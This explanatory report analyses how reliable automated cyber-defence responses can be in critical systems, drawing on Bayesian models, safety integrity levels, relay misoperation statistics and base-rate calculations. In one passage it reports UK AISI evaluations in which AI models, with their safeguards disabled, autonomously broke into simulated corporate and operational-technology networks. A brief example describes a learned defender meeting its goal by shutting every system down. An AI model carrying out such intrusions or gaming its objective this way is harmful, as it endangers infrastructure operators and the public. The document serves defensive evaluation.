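# Statistical reliability of Bayesian and learned cyber-defence responses in critical systems without human intervention

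## What an automated cyber response does, and what it means for one to be reliable

An automated cyber response is an action that software takes against a suspected attack without a person approving it first, such as blocking network traffic, isolating a machine, stopping a program or disabling a user's account. Most security software does less. An intrusion detection system, for example, watches a network and raises alerts, and a person decides how to respond. A mistaken alert wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a mistaken automated response can make a machine unavailable, and in a power grid, water plant or hospital, people's safety may depend on that machine.

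Without automation, staff in a security operations centre usually watch data from across the organisation, judge how serious an incident is and choose a response (Hammar, 2024, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*). The response can be drastic. For example, shutting down infected computers was key to containing the WannaCry attack of 2017.

The reliability of an automated response is how often the software acts when it should not, and how often it fails to act when it should, in a stated kind of network over a stated time. A demonstration in which the software stops one attack provides very little evidence about either rate.

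### One response, step by step

A hypothetical but typical water treatment plant runs its pumps, valves and chemical dosing with programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. Engineers change the controllers' programs from an engineering workstation, a normal PC with special software. An attacker who takes over that PC could rewrite the dosing program, so the plant has installed a network defender whose only power is to order a network switch to cut the workstation off.

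The defender first collects login records, network connections and alerts. One night these show a login at 02:40, then a connection to a controller that the workstation has not contacted for months, then the start of a program download. Such records are indirect and noisy evidence of an attack. On Hammar's test network, the number of alerts during an attack differed clearly from the number in normal operation, but many alerts were false, and the count also rose and fell with the number of ordinary users.

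Next it infers from the records whether an attacker controls the workstation, which it cannot observe directly. The same three records would appear if the on-call engineer had come in to deal with a failed pump.

It then decides when to act and which action to take, which Hammar treats as two linked problems. Waiting brings more evidence but also gives an attacker more time. The water plant's defender has only one action, so its problem is nearly all timing, but the number of possible actions grows quickly in larger systems. A joint report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute, as summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives the example of ten computers, each with ten programs that each have ten security settings, which already allow a thousand possible actions.

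Last, the software sends the switch a command to close the port. This step can fail too. The switch may not respond, the attacker may have moved to another machine, or the network address in the command may now belong to a different computer. A test of how well the software recognises attacks covers only the first two steps, so its score is at best an upper limit on the reliability of the whole response.

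### Rules, probabilities and learned policies

Designers have three main ways of getting from observation to action, and each would treat the 02:40 login differently.

A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote down in advance. The plant might use "cut the workstation off if a program download starts outside working hours and no work order is open". Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do. Industrial safety already relies on the same idea. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes safety systems that bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Hammar objects that in network defence, experts must write and maintain the rules, which is slow and error-prone, and that rules suit known attacks.

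A Bayesian method replaces the condition with an explicit probability model. The defender starts with a probability that the workstation is compromised and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Suppose the probability is 2 percent, which is odds of 2 to 98. The unusual connection then appears, and under the model such a connection is 20 times as likely during an attack as in normal work. The odds become 40 to 98, or about 29 percent. If the night-time download is 10 times as likely during an attack, and the two clues are otherwise unrelated, the odds become 400 to 98, or about 80 percent. This is the posterior probability, the probability of an attack given the evidence so far. When the model tracks several hidden conditions at once, the full set of current probabilities is its belief state. The defender acts when the probability passes some limit. All the numbers here are invented,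 and relying on invented numbers is also the method's weak point in practice, because the posterior is only as accurate as the estimates of how much likelier each clue is during an attack.

A policy is a rule that turns observations or beliefs into actions. When a policy is learned, nobody writes down the condition or the probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the software finds a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulated network, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. A language model can also serve as the policy by reading the logs as text and proposing a response. Learned policies can cover situations that no expert thought to list, but they can also meet a badly chosen goal in a way that nobody intended. Gilbert + Tobin give the example of an agent told to keep malware off all systems, which could do so by turning every system off.

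A designer can combine rules, Bayesian models and learned policies, for instance by using learning to find the probability at which a Bayesian defender should act. But each method has a different likely source of error, so a reviewer has to check for cases a rule omits, wrong likelihoods in a Bayesian model, and differences between a learned policy's training environment and the real plant.

### Why a plant is not an office

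Operational technology (OT) usually means the computers and networks that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. NIST's guide explains why installing the defences used in office information technology (IT) causes problems in OT, even though the two increasingly share the same hardware and software.

In an office, the main concern is data, and staff can tolerate a short outage or a reboot. In OT, human safety comes first. NIST's guide states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." The running process comes second, and even a momentary loss of service may be unacceptable. Operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Control signals have to arrive on time, so a defence that only slows the network can still do harm.

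OT equipment is itself hard to defend automatically. Components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT, and many lack error logging, password protection or the spare computing power to run security software. An automated defender therefore has less to observe. Vendors and operators also test software changes thoroughly before installing them, which makes it difficult to deploy a learned defender that its makers want to retrain every few weeks.

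Cutting off the workstation by mistake can do lasting harm, even though reopening its switch port takes a second. The controllers will normally keep running without it. But if the 02:40 login belonged to the on-call engineer, the cut may have stopped a download halfway and left a controller without a working program, or shut the engineer out while a tank was filling. Reconnecting the workstation does not undo what happened during the lost half hour. Doing nothing can be just as irreversible, since nobody can recall wrongly dosed water once people have drunk it.

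### How much a person is involved

With a human in the loop, the defender proposes an action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts at once and tells an operator, who can stop or reverse the action. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene before the action has had its effect. The last two are both automated response, and the difference between them depends on time as much as on design. If an operator needs ten minutes to reach a screen and the harm occurs within one, a system designed with a human on the loop works in practice like one with the human out of the loop.

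The argument for dropping human approval is about speed. According to Gilbert + Tobin, a defence loses its speed advantage over the attack as soon as it needs that approval. Whether approval leads to better decisions is a separate empirical question. The best recent evidence on the speed of automated attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It runs them against cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises.

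In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model had completed a 32-step attack on an undefended, simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. The same model failed on "Cooling Tower", an undefended range built around operational technology, where it got stuck in the IT sections. By May, a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

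AISI then built a harder one, "Zero Energy", with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had broken it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

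These results are impressive, but they do not show that a person is too slow to approve a response. In fifteen hours, an on-call engineer who answers the phone within ten minutes could approve the isolation of a workstation many times over. The relevant interval runs from the first sign that a defender could notice to the first damaging step. Zero Energy could not measure it, because the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no incident response. The models also had an easier task than a real attacker would, because AISI had disabled their safeguards and a misconfigured router let them start further inside the network than AISI intended. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned against treating the test as evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

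The price of an attack is a better argument for automation than the hours. At $168 a run, $10,000 buys about 60 attempts, which can run at the same time and overnight. A person who can easily handle one approval request may not manage 60. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC identified speed, persistence and low cost as the changes, while the weaknesses being attacked were old. So the case for removing approval looks strongest where nobody is on shift, such as at a small water utility at 02:40, and is much weaker at a large operator with a staffed control room.

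### Two kinds of failure and how to count them

A false action is an automated response that targets the wrong system or responds to an attack that did not exist. A missed attack is one that the system did not respond to effectively in time, so a correct decision that arrives after the dosing program has changed still counts as a miss. Both failures can occur in one incident, as when the defender isolates a healthy machine while the attacker continues from the one next to it. Making a given defender quicker to act will usually reduce misses but increase false actions.

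False actions and missed attacks need different units. Testers often count false actions per event, where an event is one item the defender examines, such as a network connection. They count missed attacks per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the protection was needed. The chance of a miss on a demand is called the probability of failure on demand. Plant operators care about a third unit, failures per hour or per year of operation.

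Converting between them can reverse which failure rate looks worse. Suppose the water plant's defender examines 10,000 connections an hour and takes a false action on one in a million. That is one false action every 100 hours, or about 88 a year. Suppose the same defender misses one attack in ten, and the plant suffers a serious attack every two years. That is one miss in 20 years. The false-action rate looked better than the miss rate before conversion, but the false actions would probably lead the engineers to have the defender switched off within a month. Much of this result is due to how rare real attacks are among all those connections.

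A failure rate from a test is also only an estimate. Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always breaks Zero Energy. A confidence bound is an upper limit on the true failure rate at a stated confidence level. With no failures in 12 runs, the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 22 percent. The same bound would apply to a defender that stopped 12 out of 12 staged attacks, so it might still miss one attack in five. Showing that it misses only one in a thousand would take far more trials.

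Even that modest bound depends on the same-distribution assumption, that future cases come independently from the same source as the test cases. AISI qualifies its own estimates of what models can do in a similar way, saying they hold for other tasks only "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". Independence is easy to lose. For example, twelve runs of one attack script against one network provide little evidence about a second script or a second network, and more repeats would not fix this. The source can also change. Hammar lists ordinary reasons, such as shifting loads, fluctuating bandwidth and failing components, and one specific to security, which is that attackers may change their strategy to get around defences.

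The change can be abrupt, as the results on the Zero Energy range show. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt to break the range. An operator who had tested a similar network against only that model would have recorded a perfect score and could have computed a valid confidence bound from it. That bound would have held for attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol but been no guide to attacks by GPT-6 Astra, and the operator could not have learned this from the test data.

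## Protective relays and safety shutdown systems: machines already trusted to act alone

For decades, power grids and industrial plants have let machines take drastic actions without human approval. A protective relay disconnects a power line, transformer or generator when it detects an electrical fault. A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts down part of a plant when a measurement reaches a dangerous level. Like an automated cyber response, each can fail by acting needlessly or by not acting in time. Engineers have long counted relay failures, and standards limit how often a shutdown system may fail. These records and standards give some idea of the evidence an automated cyber defender would need before anyone let it act alone.

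### How they act, and how engineers choose between two errors

When a tree falls on a transmission line, current rushes to the ground and the voltage near the fault drops. A relay at each end of the line continuously measures both. One common type divides voltage by current, because the result falls sharply during a fault and shows roughly how far away the fault is. If the result drops below a value an engineer chose in advance, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open and the line loses power. Modern relays make this decision within milliseconds, according to *State of Reliability* (2025), an annual review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grid. No operator could approve the disconnection in that time. If the relay or its breaker fails, a backup relay further away acts after a short delay, but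 disconnects more of the grid.

In a water treatment plant, a safety instrumented system might monitor the chlorine level in the outgoing water. A sensor measures the level, a small logic unit compares it with a fixed limit, and a valve shuts off the chlorine supply if the level is too high. The system normally has its own sensor and valve, separate from the controllers that run the dosing, so that an error in the dosing program does not also disable the protection. The system does not diagnose the cause of high chlorine, so a stuck pump and an attacker who has rewritten the dosing program lead to the same shutdown. A network defender has a harder job because it must infer a hidden cause from indirect evidence.

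Engineers can reduce missed faults by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A relay with a more sensitive setting will catch fainter faults, but it may also mistake a heavy load for a fault. In shutdown systems, engineers make a similar choice when they decide how many sensors must agree. Suppose that each chlorine sensor misses one dangerous level in 100 and gives a false alarm once in ten years. If the plant has two sensors and either can close the valve, the system misses only one dangerous level in 10,000, but needless shutdowns double to one every five years. If both sensors must agree, needless shutdowns almost disappear, but the system misses about two dangerous levels in 100. With three sensors and a majority vote, it misses about three in 10,000, and a needless shutdown requires two false alarms at the same time. Majority voting is popular because it keeps both kinds of error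 rare, although these figures hold only if the sensors fail independently.

### How often relays get it wrong

NERC collects counts of misoperations. The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that works with NERC, explains that the term covers protection that fails to operate, operates late, or operates when it should not. The following rates come from NERC's counts for the whole continent.

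| Year | Protection system operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The 2024 rate is about one misoperation for every 18 operations, which seems high for equipment that nobody supervises. The rate was slightly lower in the western part of the continent in the last quarter of 2025. The *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* from WECC, the regional body there, gives 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations, or 4.3 percent.

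The 5.6 percent misoperation rate is a share of the occasions when protection equipment operated. It leaves out the far more numerous moments when a line was healthy and the relay correctly did nothing, so it is neither a probability of failure on demand nor a rate per hour. It also depends on how many genuine faults the relays have to clear. ReliabilityFirst finds higher rates in the first and fourth quarters of the year, when lightning and vegetation cause fewer faults and the number of operations falls. Between 2023 and 2024, misoperations across the continent fell by 3 percent while operations rose by 8 percent, so most of the improvement in the rate came from the rise in operations. In the Northeast, the rate rose from 8.3 to 12.3 percent, which NERC attributes partly to a drop in operations and partly to flooding, repeated failures of the same equipment and other causes. If a cyber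 defender's makers reported false actions as a share of all its actions, its score would likewise improve in a year with more attacks, even if the software had not changed.

*NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of the same reporting system, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of relay error. The grid can usually tolerate them because its operators plan for the sudden loss of a line, but they matter when something else has already gone wrong. There were more than a thousand misoperations in 2024, and most evidently caused no transmission disturbance that met NERC's criteria for a formal analysis. But of the 60 disturbances that did meet those criteria, 34 involved a misoperation.

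Relays can also fail to trip when they should, which is more dangerous. In 2024, protection in ReliabilityFirst's region failed to disconnect a generator during a fault on the 345-kilovolt network, which could have damaged the generator. ReliabilityFirst attributed this to an "as-left" error, meaning staff had left the equipment in the wrong state after maintenance or construction. Typical examples are an open test switch, a wiring mistake, or settings loaded into the wrong relay. From 2020 to 2024, human errors such as these and incorrect settings caused 39 percent of the region's misoperations. Equipment failures caused 44 percent, and the rest had other or unknown causes. So even for a device with a simple rule, a large share of failures comes from the people who configure it, and a laboratory test of the relay's algorithm would not reveal those failures.

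### Safety integrity levels

Relay data describe performance in service. For safety instrumented systems, engineers also set a reliability target before installation. The main standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one target range for functions that act on demand and another for functions that act often or continuously. The on-demand range applies when the plant needs the function no more than once a year.

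| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, high-demand or continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The chlorine shutdown acts on demand, and the plant's operators hope never to need it. A controller that continuously keeps a process stable belongs in the last column, because any failure can immediately cause harm. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same distinction, with a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown as its on-demand example.

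These ranges count only dangerous failures. If the chlorine valve closes for no reason, the plant loses production but nobody drinks unsafe water, so engineers normally treat this as a safe failure and limit it separately. A cyber defender often has no equally safe action, because isolating a workstation can be dangerous too, so it would need a per-demand target for missed attacks and a per-hour target for harmful false actions.

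### How many clean tests a claim needs

A simple formula gives the number of tests needed to support a reliability target. Suppose that a shutdown system fails each demand with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it handles one demand correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be small if p is unacceptably high, so that a bad system would probably reveal itself. If α is the largest acceptable chance of a bad system passing, then

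(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95 percent confidence (α = 0.05) that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the threshold for SIL 3, a tester needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,995 demands without a failure after rounding up. For one failure in 10,000 demands, the threshold for SIL 4, the tester needs 29,956. When the maximum failure probability p is small, the required number is about 3 divided by p.

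Real demands arrive far too slowly for this, but testers can simulate them. At one simulated demand a minute, 2,995 take about 50 hours and 29,956 take about three weeks. The simulated demands have to resemble those the system will face in service, and the tester has to know the correct response to each.

Reliability is much harder to demonstrate for a system that operates continuously. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives T of about 3/λ. Showing a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 4, therefore takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years. Running 10,000 identical copies would reduce this to about three and a half years, provided that the software stayed unchanged and the copies met independent conditions.

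A single failure makes the target harder to reach. Suppose that the system handles 2,994 of the planned 2,995 demands and fails one. The 95 percent bound on its failure probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.0016. To get back to 0.001 with one failure on the record, the tester needs n large enough that the chance of zero or one failures is at most 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For p = 0.001 this gives 4,742 demands, an increase of 58 percent. The tester must also fix the plan in advance. A tester who stops at 2,995 if there have been no failures, but otherwise continues to 4,742, gives a system with p = 0.001 two chances to pass, and it would pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5.

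Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a cautious approach that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997 for assessing a system after a fault has been repaired. Instead of disregarding the failure, the assessor keeps it on the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing, because the repair may not have worked.

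### Why testing cannot reach the highest levels

In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone cannot prove the highest levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. The expected time to the first failure is 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Requirements this strict can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that civil aircraft are limited to 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, which still leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

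Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under a standard prior for complete ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50 percent chance of failing in the next 1,000 and about a 10 percent chance of surviving another full year. An even chance of surviving 10⁹ more hours requires 10⁹ failure-free hours first. A different prior would give different numbers, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that no reasonable prior can make up for observation that falls short by several orders of magnitude.

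Finding and fixing faults until the program is good enough brings quickly diminishing returns, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was one twenty-second of the total testing time after 40 failures, and one seventieth after 130. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from another program, whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

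Another proposal applies majority voting, a hardware technique, to software. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows any two that agree. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, the vote fails about three times in 10¹² executions, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution a second. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. Separately written versions can fail together because programmers often find the same parts of a problem difficult. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. For highly reliable programs, testing for independence is impractical. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours, none will probably occur during a hundred-year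 test.

This argument is strong, but it applies to fewer systems than people sometimes claim. Butler and Finelli note that a feasible test can demonstrate very high reliability if a system rarely receives inputs and can be run much faster than real time. They calculate that a system with one input a day would need about 16 months of testing. A SIL 3 shutdown function that acts once a year is well within what such testing can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

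### The conservative Bayesian reply

If test results alone are too weak, an assessor has to add other evidence, and Bayes' rule is the natural way to combine the two. The difficulty is the prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before any test. Few people can defend a full prior in detail. Researchers including Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini and Zhao have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

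A result from Strigini and Povyakalo, which Salako and Muhammad derive as a special case of a more general theorem, needs only one such belief. Let θ be the probability, before testing, that the software contains no fault that could make it fail. If it does contain a fault, its probability of failure on demand, x, could be anything above zero. Suppose it then handles k independent demands without failing. The theorem says that the probability of it also handling the next m demands is at least the smallest value, over all x, of

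[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ᵏ].

The denominator is the probability of the clean test if every faulty version had the same failure probability x. The numerator is the probability that the clean run also continues for m more demands. A realistic prior would spread probability over many values of x, but Salako and Muhammad prove that some single value always gives the same answer, so searching over single values is enough to find the worst case.

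If k = m = 2,995, the question is whether the system can repeat its clean test. With v = (1 − x)²⁹⁹⁵, the expression becomes [θ + (1 − θ)v²] / [θ + (1 − θ)v]. It is smallest when v = √θ / (1 + √θ), where it equals 2√θ / (1 + √θ). If the assessor thinks there is an even chance that the software is fault-free, θ is 0.5 and the minimum is 83 percent, which occurs when x is about one failure in 3,400 demands. This is the worst case because such a fault is rare enough to be missed in the first test but common enough to appear in the second.

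The table below gives the formula's results for a shutdown system that passes 2,995 tests and then faces 30 demands over a 30-year life.

| Prior probability of no fault | Lowest chance of repeating the clean test | Highest chance of any failure in the next 30 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 83% | 0.28% |
| 90% | 97% | 0.04% |

For comparison, a system that only just meets the bound of 0.001 would have a 3 percent chance of failing at least once in 30 demands. Even a weak belief that the software is fault-free raises the guaranteed chance of surviving further demands, and a strong belief raises it a lot. Without any such belief, that guaranteed chance is zero, however many tests the software has passed.

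If a single test fails, the guaranteed chance of future success drops to zero, and no later run of successes can raise it. The failure proves that the software has a fault, and the assessor in this example has claimed nothing about how often a faulty version might fail. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence for a further claim, such as a high probability that any remaining fault causes failures very rarely.

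Leaving most of the prior unstated can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many tests would justify a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 demands. An assessor whose full prior treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one fails. In one of their examples, an assessor who states only how much probability that same prior gives to three broad ranges needs 46,861, or 52,320 if one fails.

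The conclusion therefore depends on the evidence for θ. Salako and Muhammad list successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process and team. Littlewood and Strigini add simple designs and small changes to products that already have a good record, but they warn against overrating any of these. Suppose that a team has built ten similar products and all proved fault-free. An assessor who starts from ignorance would then give the eleventh an 11/12, or 92 percent, chance of also being fault-free. This figure is hard to rely on for θ because nobody has a reliable measure of when two programs are similar enough to count, and years of service may not reveal whether the first ten were fault-free. A mathematical proof can support a high θ for a small program, but it relies on a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description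 may be wrong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe that claim before testing.

The method also assumes independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption and reaches the odd conclusion that more successful runs can make a conservative assessor less confident when the prior evidence is weak. One possible explanation is that a very long run without failures may indicate that the tests resemble each other, in which case each new success provides little information about unfamiliar conditions.

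### What changes when the cause is an attacker

Relays respond to faults caused by lightning, trees and worn insulation. These causes vary with the weather and the season, but they don't adapt to exploit gaps in a relay's settings. If a shutdown system has passed 2,995 realistic demands, the failure probability estimated from them should therefore still roughly hold next year. A cyber defender's estimate covers only the attacks in the test, as with the Zero Energy range. An attacker who finds one technique that works can use it every time, so the probability of failure on demand for that attacker may be close to one. Attackers may also deliberately trigger a response to make the defender shut down something useful.

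Conservative Bayesian inference does not remove this problem, because its worst case covers every value of a fixed failure probability, and an adaptive attacker can change that probability after the test. "Fault-free" is also hard to define for a network defender. A chlorine shutdown system has a clear specification, to close the valve above a certain level, but nobody can write an equally complete one for recognising attacks, including those not yet invented. A high θ is therefore easier to justify for a small runtime guard that only blocks a few defined actions than for a learned policy that classifies activity as an attack.

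Software and networks also change after testing. This is already a problem for relays, where incorrect settings and as-left errors (mistakes left in place after maintenance or construction) are among the main causes of misoperation. A cyber defender and its network may change every few weeks, and an assessor cannot assume that an update preserves the old reliability because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount.

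An operator with a good enough simulation can repeat the tests for missed attacks after each update. At one staged attack a minute, 2,995 attacks take just over two days. Testing for false actions is harder. Suppose the water plant can accept one harmful false action in ten years, which is slightly worse than the weakest rate in SIL 1. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes 30 years of normal operation without a harmful false action. At 10,000 connections an hour, the defender would have to examine about 2.6 billion connections in that time. A computer could replay recorded traffic faster than real time, but replaying the same month 360 times would not show how the defender reacts to events missing from that month, such as a rare pump failure or an engineer logging in at 02:40.

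## When an alarm is good enough to act on: Axelsson's base-rate calculation

An automated defender usually acts on a detector's alarms, so its actions are only as reliable as those alarms. Even an accurate detector may raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare among the events it examines. Stefan Axelsson (1999) quantified this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. About ten years earlier, researchers had suggested building detection systems that people could trust to respond to intrusions unsupervised. Axelsson's calculation helps explain why that goal was still distant in 1999.

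### Two intrusions among a million records

Axelsson imagines a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about a million audit records (log entries for individual actions) a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so the base rate, the share of records that belong to attacks, is 20 in a million, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so the base rate is the same.

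Let I stand for an intrusion and A for an alarm. The detection rate P(A|I) is the chance of an alarm when there is an intrusion, and the false-alarm rate P(A|not I) is the chance of an alarm when there is none. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that an alarm is genuine:

P(I|A) = P(I) P(A|I) / [P(I) P(A|I) + P(not I) P(A|not I)].

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000. It then raises two genuine alarms and about 100 false ones a day, so the posterior probability that an alarm is genuine is 2/102, or about 2 percent. The table shows how this probability changes as the false-alarm rate falls.

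| False-alarm rate per event | False alarms a day | Posterior if the detector catches every intrusion | Posterior if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

Missing 30 percent of intrusions barely changes the posterior, while cutting false alarms a hundredfold raises it from 2 to 67 percent. Axelsson concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness, and sets a target of fewer than one per 100,000 events. Overall accuracy hides this problem, because a detector that never raised an alarm would still classify 99.998 percent of events correctly.

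In a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared this target with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The best detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, came close to the target. However, detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

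Axelsson's target also depends on the assumption of two intrusions a day. The water plant faces only one serious attack every two years. At the error rates assumed earlier, its defender would raise about 175 false alarms in that time and catch 0.9 attacks on average. Its false-alarm rate of one in a million connections is a tenth of Axelsson's target, yet the posterior probability that an alarm signals a real attack is only 0.5 percent.

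### When a 2 percent alarm justifies acting

Axelsson was writing about alarms that a person reads. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most people would stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms were false. Software keeps responding however many alarms are false, so 100 false alarms a day lead to 100 false actions. Whether that is worse than doing nothing depends on how much harm a false action does compared with a missed attack.

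Let q be the posterior, L_false the loss from a false action, and L_miss the loss from a missed attack. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − q) × L_false, because it does harm only if there is no attack. Not acting has an expected loss of q × L_miss. Acting is better when q × L_miss is greater than (1 − q) × L_false, which rearranges to

q > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

At a posterior of 2 percent, acting is therefore better if a missed attack costs more than 49 times as much as a false action. Many responses on office networks would easily meet this condition. Suppose that a false alarm disconnects a laptop for ten minutes and costs $50 in lost work, while a missed attack spreads ransomware and costs $500,000. Acting is then better at any posterior above 0.01 percent. On Axelsson's network, the 100 false disconnections would cost $5,000 a day, and the two correct ones would save $1 million.

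The water plant is a harder case because the decision depends on how often a rare side effect occurs. Suppose that cutting off the engineering workstation by mistake usually costs $2,000 in staff time, and a missed attack costs $5 million. The threshold is then 0.04 percent, so even an alarm with a posterior of 0.5 percent justifies the cut. But if one false cut in 100 stops a program download halfway or locks out an engineer at a critical moment, and causes $5 million of damage, the average false cut costs $52,000. The threshold rises to about 1 percent, and the same alarm no longer justifies the cut. The plant would need to observe hundreds of false cuts to estimate how often such damage occurs.

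The formula also holds only if the response prevents the entire loss. If the response works with probability r, the threshold becomes L_false / (L_false + r × L_miss). If it works half the time, an alarm with a 2 percent chance of being real justifies acting only when the loss from a missed attack is more than 98 times the loss from a false action. Some operators will not trade one loss against the other, because under NIST's guide any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

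Applying the threshold requires a probability, but many detectors produce only a score that ranks events by how suspicious they are. A score of 0.8 from such a detector may correspond to a posterior probability of 80 percent on one network and 1 percent on another. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a case study of one detector for industrial control systems, found that better ranking did not ensure well-calibrated alarms.

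### False alarms on real networks

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated Axelsson's exercise for individual network packets. He took a 2011 traffic figure of 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, and assumed that 0.37 percent of packets would cause a false alarm. That gives about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. The projection combined one study's error rate with another network's traffic and counted every packet separately. Real workloads were much smaller. In a survey Erbacher cites, 37 percent of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour.

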